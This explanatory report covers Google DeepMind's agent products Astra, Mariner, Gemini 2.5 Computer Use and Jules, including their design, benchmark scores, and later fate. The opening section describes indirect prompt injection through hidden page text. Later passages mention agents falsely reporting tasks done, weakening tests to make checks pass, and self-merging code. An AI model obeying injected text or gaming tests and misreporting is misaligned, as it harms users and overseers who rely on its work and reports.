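# Google DeepMind's 2025 agent products: Project Astra, Project Mariner, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and Jules

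## Google's plan for a universal assistant and the Project Astra demonstrations

In 2024 and 2025, Google and its AI research laboratory, Google DeepMind, moved from chatbots, which answer questions, toward agents, which carry out tasks. In *Google I/O 2025*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2025), defined agents as systems that combine AI models with tools to "take actions on your behalf and under your control". For example, an agent can recommend a restaurant, as a chatbot does, and then open the booking site and reserve a table.

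Computer use is one way for an agent to act. The model receives a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and then receives a new screenshot showing the result. Because the method relies only on what a person would see, it can in principle work with any app or website, including those without an API. The drawback is that the model takes in everything on the page, regardless of who wrote it.

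That drawback makes indirect prompt injection possible. Somebody plants instructions in content that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. Suppose a person asks an agent to copy out a pancake recipe, and the recipe's author has hidden white text on the white background telling any AI to write like a pirate. If the agent returns the recipe in pirate talk, the injection has worked. Google warns in *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, a 2026 help page, that the same trick could lead an agent to place an order without confirmation or change a delivery address.

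Project Astra, Project Mariner, Jules and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use are Google agent products built on Gemini, the company's family of AI models, which shares its name with Google's chatbot app. Project Astra, first shown in May 2024, is a prototype assistant that follows its user's surroundings through the camera and microphone of a phone or a pair of glasses. Project Mariner, from December 2024, operates a web browser. Jules, also from December 2024, works on a programmer's code in the background. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, released on October 7, 2025, is a model that outside developers can use to build their own screen-operating agents.

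### The universal assistant

Project Astra was the first of the four products and had the broadest aim. In The Verge's *Project Astra is the future of AI at Google* (2024), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the idea went back four or five years. He described a "universal assistant" that would always be with its user and would be multimodal, meaning it could handle images and sound as well as text. In Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* (May 2025), he defined it more fully as an AI that is intelligent, understands its user's context, and can plan and act for the user on any device. Google intended the Gemini app to become this assistant. Hassabis also tied the plan to a longer research program to develop Gemini into a "world model", a system that can simulate parts of the world and so try out a plan before acting on it.

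That month, heise online's *For smartphones and glasses* pointed out that Google had been making versions of this promise for years, first with Google Now and then with Google Assistant.

In *Google's 'universal AI assistant' prototype can now do stuff for you* (Pierce, 2025), Greg Wayne, a research director at Google DeepMind, described Astra as "kind of the concept car of a universal AI assistant". The team tested features in the prototype, moved those that worked into Gemini or other products, and then went on to something else. Astra demonstrations were therefore not quite product announcements, although Google showed them on the same stage as its products.

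### How the prototype worked

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which does nothing until it receives a question, Astra had to process its surroundings before anyone asked about them. One question in Google's first demonstration was "Did you see where I left my glasses?" (Fortune, 2024). To answer it, the system needs a record of where the glasses were, even though that was unimportant at the time.

The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* page describes how the prototype built such a record. The prototype continuously encoded video frames into a form the model could process. It then combined the video and the user's speech into a single timeline of events, so it could connect a spoken "that" with whatever the camera was showing at the time. Finally, it cached this information so that it could answer later questions without processing the whole recording again.

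According to PPC Land, Wayne said in December 2024 that the system took in about one video frame per second and held ten minutes of active memory. That is roughly 600 frames. Engadget's *Project Astra, Google's vision for a universal AI assistant* noted that the May 2024 version could keep only 30 seconds. One frame per second is plenty for a pair of glasses lying on a desk, but presumably much less suitable for a quick movement, which can begin and end between two frames.

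Delay was also a problem, because people notice even a short lag in conversation. Google DeepMind called getting the response time down to a conversational level a difficult engineering challenge, but gave no figure for it. Later upgrades added native audio, which lets the model work with speech directly. By April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* page listed conversation in 24 languages, filtering of background talk, and a longer-term memory for user preferences and details from past sessions. In Google's *Listen to our podcast conversation about Project Astra*, Wayne compared the assistant to "a little parrot on your shoulder". The prototype ran on Android phones and experimental glasses, and its memory carried over between them, so a user could start a conversation on one device and continue it on the other.

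### The bicycle repair and the headphones

At its developer conference on May 20, 2025, Google played a video of a man repairing a bicycle while talking to Astra on his phone. Tom's Guide's *Project Astra is back and better than ever* (2025) describes the video most fully. The man asks for the manual for his brand of bike. Astra finds one online, asks which topic he needs, then opens the document and scrolls to the page on brakes. When he gets stuck on a stripped screw, he asks for a YouTube video that might help. Astra opens the YouTube app, scrolls through the results and picks a clip that looks relevant.

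He also needs a hex nut of a particular size. Astra searches his email for a bike shop's message with the specification, and when he points the camera at a bin of assorted nuts, it highlights the right one on the phone's screen. Another part is missing, so he asks for the nearest bike shop, and Astra phones the shop to ask about stock. When somebody interrupts Astra while it is reading instructions aloud, it goes quiet until they have finished and resumes with "As I was saying...". Later it reports that the shop has the part and asks whether to place a pickup order. The man then asks for a basket for his dog, and Astra refers to the dog by name.

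Tom's Guide said Astra made the phone call proactively, whereas it needed the man's approval to place the order. A mistaken call to a shop does little harm and a mistaken purchase does more, so it is sensible to require approval before the purchase.

Android Authority's *Google shows off its next-gen AI assistant* (2025) notes that the video showed a screen-recording indicator, a glow around the edge of the display and marks where taps and swipes landed. Astra was therefore probably reading the screen and simulating taps and swipes, which is computer use on a phone. Android Authority had not previously heard of a Google agent that could control an Android phone. It was unclear whether the model ran on the phone or on Google's servers.

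Android Authority also noticed that the video seemed to run at double speed while the agent was working, whereas Google had presented its 2024 demonstrations as single continuous takes in real time. The newer video is therefore poor evidence of how fast or dependably the prototype could work, though it is good evidence that the prototype could perform the individual steps at least once.

Google published no success rates for Astra. There were none in Hassabis's post or on the project page in 2024, April 2026 or November 2026. This omission matters more for a chain of actions than for a single answer. The repair has at least six steps that could fail: the manual, the page, the video, the email, the nut and the call. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 53% of the time. The 90% figure is hypothetical, but a polished video would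 look the same whether the true rate was higher or lower.

Pierce saw a smaller demonstration in person. A DeepMind product manager pointed a phone at a pair of Sony headphones and asked which model they were. Astra narrowed it down to two nearly identical models. The manager asked it to find the manual and explain how to pair the headphones with the phone, then interrupted and told it to open the settings and do the pairing itself. Astra did so after the manager switched on screen viewing by hand, a step the team still hoped to automate. Pierce found the result impressive but thought the task was about as simple as one could think of.

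### Deciding when to speak

The most ambitious addition in 2025 was proactive speech. Astra could now start talking in response to something it saw through the camera, without being asked. Wayne gave the example of a student doing homework. Astra might point out a mistake as it happens, while an ordinary assistant would wait to be asked to check the finished page. It might also tell someone on a fasting diet that their time to eat was nearly over.

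An assistant has to judge when to interrupt, what tone to use, how to help and when to keep quiet. Hassabis called this skill "reading the room" and told Pierce that it is much harder to teach a computer than people expect. Humans are fairly good at it, but it is hard to study or measure, and without a clear measure it is hard to train. If Astra spoke up when nobody wanted it to, Hassabis said, "no one would use it".

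Some arithmetic supports the worry. A chatbot speaks when the user asks it something, but a proactive assistant has to keep deciding whether to speak, and the right choice is nearly always silence. If the system decided once per frame, at one frame per second, an error rate of 1% would produce 36 unwanted remarks an hour. Google has not described how Astra decides, so this calculation only illustrates the problem.

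Proactive help also needs a great deal of personal information. Google had connected Astra to its other services, so that it could, for example, use a calendar to tell the user when to leave for an appointment, or find a booking number in an email as the user walked up to a hotel desk. Laptop Mag's *Google makes a bold pitch for an all-encompassing AI* described Astra as more deeply integrated into a person's online life than Microsoft's Copilot, and likened it to "the sun in your personal solar system". Pierce listed privacy among the unsolved problems. Google cited its large research project on the ethics of advanced assistants, and said that the work continued to inform its development and deployment.

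### What reached the public

In May 2025 the public could use a fairly small part of Astra. Gemini Live, the Gemini app's spoken-conversation mode, had adopted Astra's camera and screen sharing, so users could talk with it about an object in front of the camera or an app on the screen. Pichai announced that all Android users already had these features and that iPhone users would start to get them that day. Only trusted testers, a limited group Google had admitted to the prototype, could use the improved memory and phone control. Google gave no clear release date for either.

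A separate group of testers tried the Visual Interpreter, a version for blind and low-vision people that describes the surroundings aloud as the camera moves. Google developed it with Aira, a service that connects these users with human interpreters. Google offered it with live oversight by professionals, a reasonable precaution when the user may be unable to check the description.

Most of the other features had reached products by late 2026, though under different names and often in a narrower form. Phone control is the clearest example. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) announced a beta feature in February that let Gemini operate selected food, grocery and ride-hailing apps on Pixel 10 and Samsung Galaxy S26 phones, at first in the United States and South Korea. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place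 orders*, the apps ran in a virtual window sealed off from the rest of the phone, and Google's cloud processed what appeared there. In the 2025 video, by contrast, Astra seemed to move freely between a document, YouTube and email. The user normally has to complete the final step, such as placing the order. Google warned on its help page that Gemini might tap the wrong button, add the wrong quantity or report a task as done when it was not.

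The call to the bike shop became a real feature sooner. Google (2025) described a feature of its search engine, available in the United States, that phones local shops to ask whether they have a product in stock and sends the user a summary. A broader version followed in September 2026. In *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, Oberoi (2026) reported that Gemini could get through automated menus, wait on hold and talk to a business, while the user followed a live transcript and could take over at any point. Only paying American subscribers with a Pixel 11 and a test version of Google's phone app could try it. In *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait*, Blake (2026) noted that Gemini could ask about product availability, among other things.

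Gemini Live gained memory and email features in August 2026. *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (Joshi, 2026) announced that it could draw on past conversations, sort a Gmail inbox by voice and hand longer jobs to Gemini Spark, an agent that works in the background. Neither that announcement nor Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) includes proactive speech, in which the assistant comments on what the camera shows without being asked.

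The glasses took longest, with Google opening pre-orders on November 12, 2026 (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). The Gemini glasses have a 12-megapixel camera, frames by Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, and engineering by Samsung. Google set December 10 as the start of sales. Gemini 4 Live, the model behind their voice assistant, starts to speak after 0.39 seconds, compared with 1.44 seconds for its predecessor, according to *Google speeds up Gemini AI ahead of smart glasses launch* (Rojas, 2026). The 0.39-second figure measures the delay that Google DeepMind called so difficult in 2024, though in a much later system than the Astra prototype.

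The smart glasses raised privacy concerns again, this time for bystanders as well as the wearer. According to Slashdot's *Google Pushes Privacy Angle As Gemini-Powered Smartglasses Debut* (2026), Google responded with a tamper-resistant recording light, automatic redaction of faces and restrictions on real-time facial recognition. These measures mostly address bystanders' privacy and do little to settle what Google may do with the wearer's own data.

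The name Astra does not appear in Google's list of 100 announcements from its May 2026 conference, and Joshi did not use it for the new Gemini Live features. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* page was still online, with a waitlist for prospective testers, and the company still called Astra a research prototype.

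## Agents that operate a browser: Project Mariner and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use

Project Mariner had a narrower job than Astra because it only operated a web browser. Google announced it on December 11, 2024, together with the first Gemini 2.0 model, and gave it to trusted testers as an experimental Chrome extension. Cuthbertson (2024), in *Google’s latest AI will change the way we use the internet forever*, reported that it was previously called Project Jarvis internally.

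### The Chrome extension

The extension gave the model the pixels on the screen and the elements behind them, such as text, code, images and forms. According to *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024), Mariner could type, scroll or click only in the user's active tab. This kept the agent's actions in the user's view, but it presumably also tied up the browser, because switching tabs would have stopped Mariner from acting on the page it was using.

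Mariner was slow in Google's demonstration video, in which a Google employee, Jaclyn Konzelmann, asked it to find contact information for four outdoor companies. Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner* noted that the job took close to 12 minutes and that Konzelmann had to word the request very carefully, telling the agent to "memorize" and "remember" parts of it. Many people could have done it faster by hand. Hassabis acknowledged that Mariner was slow and not always accurate, and predicted rapid improvement.

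### Ten tasks on virtual machines

In May 2025 Google moved Mariner's work from the user's computer to virtual machines (separate simulated computers) in Google's cloud. Some of the press later mistook this version for the debut. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026), for example, dates Mariner's introduction to the May 2025 conference, but Pichai said there that Google had released the prototype the previous December.

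The new version was open to US adults who subscribed to Google AI Ultra, which cost $249.99 a month. According to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*, a subscriber could run up to ten tasks at once, if capacity allowed. The user typed a description of each task on a Google website and could then watch the agent's browser live, with a written list of its steps. The user could also pause the task, cancel it or take over the controls. When Mariner needed an answer to continue, it paused the task and listed it under "Needs attention".

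Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* page gives three examples of suitable tasks. In the first, the agent uses a résumé to find matching jobs on a listings site. In the second, it finds a recent furniture order in the user's email and looks on Taskrabbit for somebody to assemble the furniture. In the third, it takes a family recipe from Google Drive and adds the missing ingredients to an Instacart shopping cart.

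Google also added a feature called "teach and repeat". The user opened the Chrome extension, shared a window and performed a task while explaining each step aloud. Mariner turned the recording into a written procedure, which the user could edit by rewording steps, reordering them or changing variables such as a link. Once Mariner had completed the task successfully, the user could run the saved procedure again. The narration and editing matter because a recording alone is ambiguous. For example, a video of someone buying oat milk from a particular shop does not show whether next week's order should keep the shop, the milk or both.

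Google designed Mariner to refuse requests that it recognized as harmful or that violated the company's policy on prohibited uses. It was supposed to ask before accepting terms of service or completing a financial transaction, and it might stop to have the user type in passwords and payment details. Google warned, however, that these features might not always work, and told users to supervise the agent closely when a task was important or involved a sensitive account. That advice is hard to reconcile with running ten tasks at once, since a person can't closely watch ten live views.

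### The action loop

Pichai also promised in May 2025 to offer Mariner's computer-use ability to outside developers through the Gemini API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to Google's models. Automation Anywhere and UiPath, which sell software for automating office work, were already testing it. Pichai expected wider access that summer, but the public preview of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use did not open until October 7. The model is a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro trained further to operate user interfaces. According to Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), versions of it already powered Mariner and some Google Search features.

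The model cannot click on anything by itself. It proposes an action, and a program written by the developer carries the action out. The two work in a loop:

1. The developer's program sends the model the user's request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions.
2. The model returns a function call, which is a structured instruction naming an action, such as a click, and its details, such as the position. For certain actions, including purchases, it may also ask for the user's confirmation.
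3. The program executes the action in the browser.
4. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model with the page's current web address. The model then proposes the next action, as in step 2.

The loop ends when the model has finished the task, when an error occurs, or when the user or a safety check stops it.

Google's *Computer use*, the current guide for developers, contains an example in which a user wants a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii. The model responds to the first screenshot with a click at (450, 120), meant for the search box. These numbers are not pixels. The model places every action on a grid of 1000 by 1000, whatever the size of the screen, and the developer's program converts the position. On a screen 1440 pixels wide and 900 pixels high, the conversion is:

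- horizontal: 450 / 1000 × 1440 = 648
- vertical: 120 / 1000 × 900 = 108

The program therefore clicks on the pixel at (648, 108). One unit of the grid is 1.44 pixels wide and 0.9 pixels high on this screen, which is precise enough for any ordinary button. With the grid, the developer never has to give the model the screen size.

The next screenshot shows whether the click selected the search box. If it did, the model can propose typing the destination; if not, the model can try to correct itself. Google's sample program gives each page up to five seconds to load, then waits another second before taking the next screenshot. Without such a delay, the model might choose a button on a half-loaded page, and the button might move before the click arrived. Google warns developers that pop-ups and layout changes can still confuse the model.

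A developer can also remove actions from the model's list or add new ones. Two tests of the same model can give different results if they allow different actions, because tasks are easier when the model can open any web address directly than when it must navigate by clicking.

### The October 2025 tests

A harness is the software that executes a model's actions. In a test, it also sets conditions such as the instructions the model receives and the actions available to it. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, it published results from more than one harness, including one belonging to Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for automated programs. The scores below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) and give the percentage of tasks each model completed. The competitors were two of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's computer-use model, which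 also powered the company's Operator product.

| Test | Source of the score | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Official leaderboard | 69.0% | – | – | 61.3% (Operator) |
| Online-Mind2Web | Browserbase | 65.7% | 55.0% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| WebVoyager | Official leaderboard, self-reported | 88.9% | – | – | 87.0% |
| WebVoyager | Browserbase | 79.9% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 61.0% |
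| AndroidWorld | Google DeepMind | 69.7% | 56.0% | 62.1% | No access |

Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager both consist of tasks on real websites. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) describes how the company ran them. For Online-Mind2Web, the model had one attempt at each task. Three people independently judged whether it had followed all the instructions and reached a correct answer, and the majority decided. The benchmark's organizers then validated the results. Their rules require an agent to start at a specified website and not use search engines, so Google removed the model's search action and its ability to go directly to a web address.

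By 2025, some of WebVoyager's 643 tasks were out of date, such as those about flights on a date in February 2024 or products that shops no longer sold. Google moved the dates into the future and dropped the tasks that were still impossible, which left 559. Counting impossible tasks as failures would be unfair, but excluding them has a large effect on the score. The 88.9% score represents about 497 of the 559 tasks, which would be only 77% of the original 643. Google DeepMind cautioned that self-reported WebVoyager results are difficult to compare because other developers ran the test at different times and dropped different tasks.

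Browserbase's runs avoid part of this problem. Every model received the same tasks and prompts and visited the same websites on the same day, and people judged the outcomes. The date matters because websites change. Sites also try to block automated visitors, and a blocked agent fails however good its model is.

Gemini scored 3.3 points lower on Browserbase's harness than on the official leaderboard for Online-Mind2Web, and 9 points lower for WebVoyager. OpenAI's model scored 17 and 26 points lower, so Gemini's lead on WebVoyager was 18.9 points on Browserbase's harness but 1.9 by the other method. Some of OpenAI's drop may have come from testing different systems, because the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard score belongs to Operator, a finished product, whereas Browserbase tested the model available to developers. A shared harness is fairer than a collection of self-reported scores, but it can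 still suit one model better than another. Oddly, for instance, the older Claude Sonnet 4 beat Sonnet 4.5 on Online-Mind2Web and AndroidWorld, while the newer model was far ahead on a test of desktop tasks. Gemini led on every row of the table, which is fairly good evidence that it was the best of these models at operating a browser, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

The AndroidWorld result deserves more caution, because Google tested its competitor's models itself. It ran the tasks on simulated Pixel 6 phones and gave the models only screenshots. Google removed the actions that make no sense on a phone from Gemini's setup, but left about a dozen unsuitable actions in the setup for the Claude models and told them in the prompt not to use them. It tried to match the two setups closely in other respects, but Anthropic might have set up its own models differently.

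For similar reasons, comparing these scores with Mariner's is not a reliable way to measure progress. Hassabis reported 83.5% on WebVoyager for Mariner in December 2024. The October 2025 model scored either 5.4 points higher or 3.6 points lower, depending on which of its two scores is used. But Mariner ran on Gemini 2.0, read web elements as well as pixels, and was tested on the websites as they were ten months earlier. Mariner's own score also depended on how it was set up. Hassabis specified that 83.5% was for a single agent, while the *Mariner* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalog of agents, lists 90.5% on the same benchmark.

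Google's launch material is also inconsistent about Gemini's accuracy on Online-Mind2Web. The announcement included a chart of accuracy against speed, based on Browserbase's runs, where Gemini is labeled "70%+" with a delay of about 225 seconds, presumably per task. The model card lists 65.7% for the same test on the same harness, and even the official leaderboard score is only 69.0%. Google did not explain the difference in the announcement, the card or the supplementary document, though the chart may reflect a different run. The 65.7% figure is the better one to use because it appears next to the competitors' exact scores.

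In the model card, Google gave no score for OSWorld, a test of tasks on a desktop computer, and stated that the model did not yet support control of an operating system. Competitors had reported OSWorld scores of 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 42.2% for Sonnet 4 and 38.1% for OpenAI's model. Google's claim to lead the field therefore applied only to browsers and phones.

### Mariner's closure and its successors

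Google closed Mariner on May 4, 2026, about 17 months after its debut. It gave no warning, according to a PCMag report quoted in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). A notice on the product's website said "its technology voyaged to other Google products" and suggested Gemini Agent for complex tasks. Android Authority, citing Wired, reported that Google had already moved staff off the Mariner team in March.

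Android Authority suggested two reasons for the closure. Agents that work from screenshots are slow because they need a lot of computing power, and they sometimes select the wrong thing. Users had also turned to agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, which can edit files and write code as well as click on links. These explanations, which are not Google's, fit the failure of an expensive standalone product better than a failure of computer use in general, because Google kept investing in computer use.

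By the time Google closed Mariner, it had spent a year putting the technology into other products, including Gemini Agent, according to The Verge's *Google shuts down Project Mariner*. Pichai had previewed this approach in May 2025 with an "Agent Mode" for the Gemini app. In his example, the agent looked for an apartment on sites such as Zillow, adjusted the search filters and scheduled a tour. It did part of this through the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced by Anthropic that lets agents connect directly to other services. A direct connection avoids a series of screenshots and clicks, so it makes sense for an agent to operate the screen only where no such connection exists.

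Google also built an agent called auto browse into Chrome. Gemini now opens in a side panel, and according to Google's *The new era of browsing*, a user can keep working in one tab while using the panel for a different task. Google's testers used the panel to compare options across many tabs, summarize reviews from several sites and find time for events in crowded calendars. Mariner began as a Chrome add-on for a small group of testers.

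On June 24, 2026, Google made computer use a built-in tool of its main Flash model, so developers no longer needed a special model for it (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). The tool worked in browsers, on phones and on desktops. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google opened to developers, businesses and consumers on October 13, 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), also supports it. Google's guide no longer lists the 2.5 model. It describes Argon as the most capable option but recommends the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash for computer use. A likely reason is that the loop calls the model after nearly every action, so small differences in speed and price add up over a long task.

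Levytam (2026), in *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You*, reported that desktop control reached consumers in November, letting paying subscribers have Gemini work across files, desktop apps and websites in a background window. Google's specialized model had not supported desktop control thirteen months earlier.

### Computer-use scores in 2026

The 2025 results are now out of date. OSWorld-Verified is a revised version of the desktop test that Google skipped. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the revised test's tasks in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. The best system of any kind, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, reached 90.2%. The research group Epoch AI cautions that a near-perfect score on the original 361-task OSWorld would show only that a model can do simple, realistic tasks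 on a Linux computer.

In *OSWorld2.0*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argued that existing tests had become too short and simple to reveal the limits of the best agents, and built a harder one. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI. Each task has many checkpoints, so agents can be scored either on the tasks in which they pass every checkpoint or with partial credit for the share they pass. An agent that passed a third of the checkpoints in every task would score zero by the first method and 33% by the second.

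Google's models did not do especially well on this test. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* shows 33.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 30.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 41.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. These appear to be partial-credit scores, so the Gemini models probably completed a smaller share of the tasks in full. The Gemini 3.1 Pro figure comes from Alibaba, which makes competing models, and Yutori has its own agent on the leaderboard. Both Gemini scores predate the release of Gemini 4 Argon and may understate what Google's newest model can do.

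## Jules, the background coding agent

Jules worked directly on a software project's files, unlike Project Mariner, which worked through a browser. Google designed it so that programmers could hand over a job and do something else in the meantime.

An ordinary code-completion tool suggests the next few words or lines in the programmer's editor. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion, and still decides which files to change and whether the result works. An asynchronous coding agent finds the relevant files, changes them, tests the result and returns with proposed changes, and the programmer can do other work in the meantime. Korevec (2025) drew the same contrast in *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*, describing Jules as "not a code-completion sidekick". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), who finds the word "agent" infuriatingly vague, thought "asynchronous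 coding agent" was clear enough to be useful.

Because Jules works in the background, it may misinterpret a request and finish the wrong task before anyone notices. This wastes more time than a bad code suggestion, which a programmer can dismiss in a second.

### One task from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, an app splits restaurant bills evenly but has a bug that rounds each share down to a whole cent. When three people split $10.00, the app charges each of them $3.33, so one cent of the bill goes unpaid.

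The app's programmer keeps the project's files and their history in a repository on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. She selects the repository in Jules and describes the bug. According to Google's *Changelog* (2025), from June 2025 she could also start the task by adding the label "jules" to a bug report on GitHub.

Jules copies the repository into a new virtual machine in Google's cloud and installs any other software the app needs. It reads the code and any instructions for agents in the project's AGENTS.md file. Then it writes a plan, which might be to find the function that divides the bill, write a test that reproduces the missing cent, correct the function and run all the tests. The programmer can edit the plan before approving it.

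Jules then changes the files and runs the tests, which are small programs that compare the code's output with known answers. The new test checks that three shares of a $10.00 bill add up to $10.00. When Jules has finished, it shows the programmer a diff, a list of the lines it removed and added. She can publish the changes as a branch, a separate version of the code, and open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Somebody then reviews the proposal and decides whether to merge it.

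Jules's changes stay out of the main version of the code until a person merges them, so that person can catch a mistake first, but only if they read the diff carefully. A browser agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone reviews them. If Mariner ordered the wrong groceries, for example, the user had already paid for them.

On the day the beta opened, Willison tried Jules from his phone, pasting in a GitHub discussion without further instructions. The resulting pull request had failing tests, although Google had promised "test verified patches" in its launch notes. One hurried trial is poor evidence of how often this happened.

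### From preview to paid product

Google announced its new coding agents on December 11, 2024, in *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers* (Basu Mallick and Korevec, 2024), and at first made Jules available only to trusted testers. The public beta, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, opened on May 19, 2025, free and without a waitlist. Willison noted that OpenAI had launched its Codex agent the week before, and that Microsoft had announced a coding agent for GitHub Copilot that same day.

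In Jules's first two weeks, Google added computing power to shorten the queues and raised the limit to 60 tasks a day. It also reported cutting "failure cases" by two-thirds, but did not give the original number or define a failure.

Jules left beta on August 6, 2025, when Google introduced higher limits for subscribers to its AI Pro and AI Ultra plans. The table compares the later beta limits with those in Google's *Limits and Plans*.

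| Access | Tasks per day | Tasks at once |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, from May 30, 2025 | 60 | 5 |
| Free tier after the beta | 15 | 3 |
| AI Pro | 100 | 15 |
| AI Ultra | 300 | 60 |

People who didn't pay therefore ended up with a quarter of the daily tasks they had been allowed in the beta.

Google's main usage figure also dates from August 2025. In *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone*, Google reported that thousands of developers had given Jules tens of thousands of tasks, which produced more than 140,000 publicly shared "code improvements". The changelog more specifically calls them "public commits", which are saved sets of changes, and one task can produce several. The total shows that people used Jules a good deal, but not how many of its changes they kept or whether those changes improved the code.

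Two days after the beta ended, Google added an interactive plan, in which Jules asked clarifying questions before settling on an approach. This is useful for bugs like the bill-splitting one, where the code alone can't show whether the app's owners want the extra cent charged to the first person on the list or to the person who paid the bill. From that day, Jules could also search the web for technical documentation, so it was now reading text written by strangers.

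### The critic

In August 2025, Google also added the critic, which reviewed each proposed change before the user saw it. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) explains that the critic read the finished change and its description, then reported any problems to Jules rather than repairing the code itself. Jules revised the change, and the critic could then review it again, until it found no more problems.

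Suppose Jules fixes the bill-splitting app by adding one cent to the first person's share. Three people splitting $10.00 now pay $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33, which is correct, so the test passes. But if they split $20.00, the app rounds each share down to $6.66, leaving two cents over. The fix adds back only one of them, so the total is $19.99. No test covers a $20.00 bill, so the tests don't reveal the mistake.

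The critic might catch this bug. One of Google's sample comments, "Output matches expected cases but fails on unseen inputs," fits it exactly. In response, Jules could rewrite the function to hand out the leftover cents one at a time, giving shares of $6.67, $6.67 and $6.66.

Google gave two other examples of problems the critic could flag. One is a change that compiles but silently drops a required piece of information. The other is code that gives the right answer but takes time proportional to the square of the amount of data, so ten times as much data takes about a hundred times as long. A test with little data would probably miss the slowdown.

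Korevec and colleagues distinguish the critic from linters, which check code against fixed rules, and from tests, which check particular results. The critic assesses whether a change does what it is meant to do, without needing a correct solution for comparison. It can therefore find problems that no one thought to test for, but its approval is weaker evidence than a passed test, because the first version only read the code and did not run it. It could miss a bug or flag correct code, and if it used the same model as Jules, it probably missed some of the same problems. Google still told users to review the code carefully.

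The design borrows from actor-critic reinforcement learning, a training method in which one part of a system acts, another evaluates the action, and both learn from the results. In Jules, the critic's comments affected only the current task and did not retrain either model.

When Google introduced the critic, it said it was aiming for fewer "slop PRs" (poor-quality pull requests), better test coverage and stronger security, but it published no measured gains. In September 2025, it let users watch the critic's evaluation in real time, which made individual judgments easier to inspect but did not show how often they were right.

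In January 2026, Google added a second agent to check plans that would go ahead without a person's approval. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates, but gives neither the original rate nor the method of measurement. If 20 of every 100 tasks had failed before, a relative reduction of 9.5% would leave about 18 failures, a modest improvement. The figure is for checking plans, so it provides no evidence about the earlier critic that reviewed code.

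### Working without being asked

At first, Jules started work only when somebody gave it a task. *New updates make Jules a proactive AI partner* (Kulkarni, 2025) describes the features that changed this on December 10, 2025. With Suggested Tasks, Jules scanned a repository for "TODO" comments, which programmers leave to mark unfinished work, and proposed ways to deal with them. Paying subscribers could turn this on for up to five repositories, and Jules needed approval before acting on a suggestion. In January 2026, Google extended the feature to code that could run faster.

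Releasebot's *Jules Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's own notes, describes Scheduled Tasks, a feature open to everyone. A user could set up a recurring job, such as a weekly check for outdated components, and Jules would do the work and open a pull request each time.

Kulkarni's evidence for this approach came from the team behind Stitch, Google's AI design agent. The team set up a group of Jules agents that ran daily, each with a job such as patching security flaws or improving accessibility. Kulkarni reported that Jules became one of the largest contributors to Stitch's repository. This shows that one team found the agents worth running, though an agent that makes small changes every day can rank high among contributors without doing the most valuable work.

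Jules also began to fix its own failures. The December update connected it to Render, a service that hosts websites and apps. When Render failed to build a version containing Jules's changes, Jules read the error logs and wrote a fix. In February 2026, Google announced a similar process in *Auto-Fixing CI Failures and configure Jules to commit as you*, this time for the automated checks that GitHub can run on each pull request. If a check failed, Jules received the error, changed the code and resubmitted it without human help.

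Such a loop saves a programmer from copying error messages back and forth, but an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening the test instead of correcting the code. In the bill-splitting app, for example, it could change the test to expect $9.99. A reviewer therefore has to look at changes to the tests as closely as changes to the code.

The February update also let users choose whether Jules's commits carried Jules's name, their own or both. Google presented this as a way to credit the people who started the work and to show reviewers who was directing it. But if users listed only themselves, the authorship record no longer showed that an agent had written the code.

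In all these features, a person still decided whether to merge the result. TestingCatalog's *Google tests fully autonomous plan in Jules agent* reported that Google was experimenting with a mode in which Jules would merge its own pull requests. This would save review time. An Ultra subscriber who used all 300 daily tasks and spent five minutes reviewing each one would need 25 hours a day. But automatic merging would also remove the check that kept Jules's mistakes out of the main version.

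### Closure and the move to Antigravity

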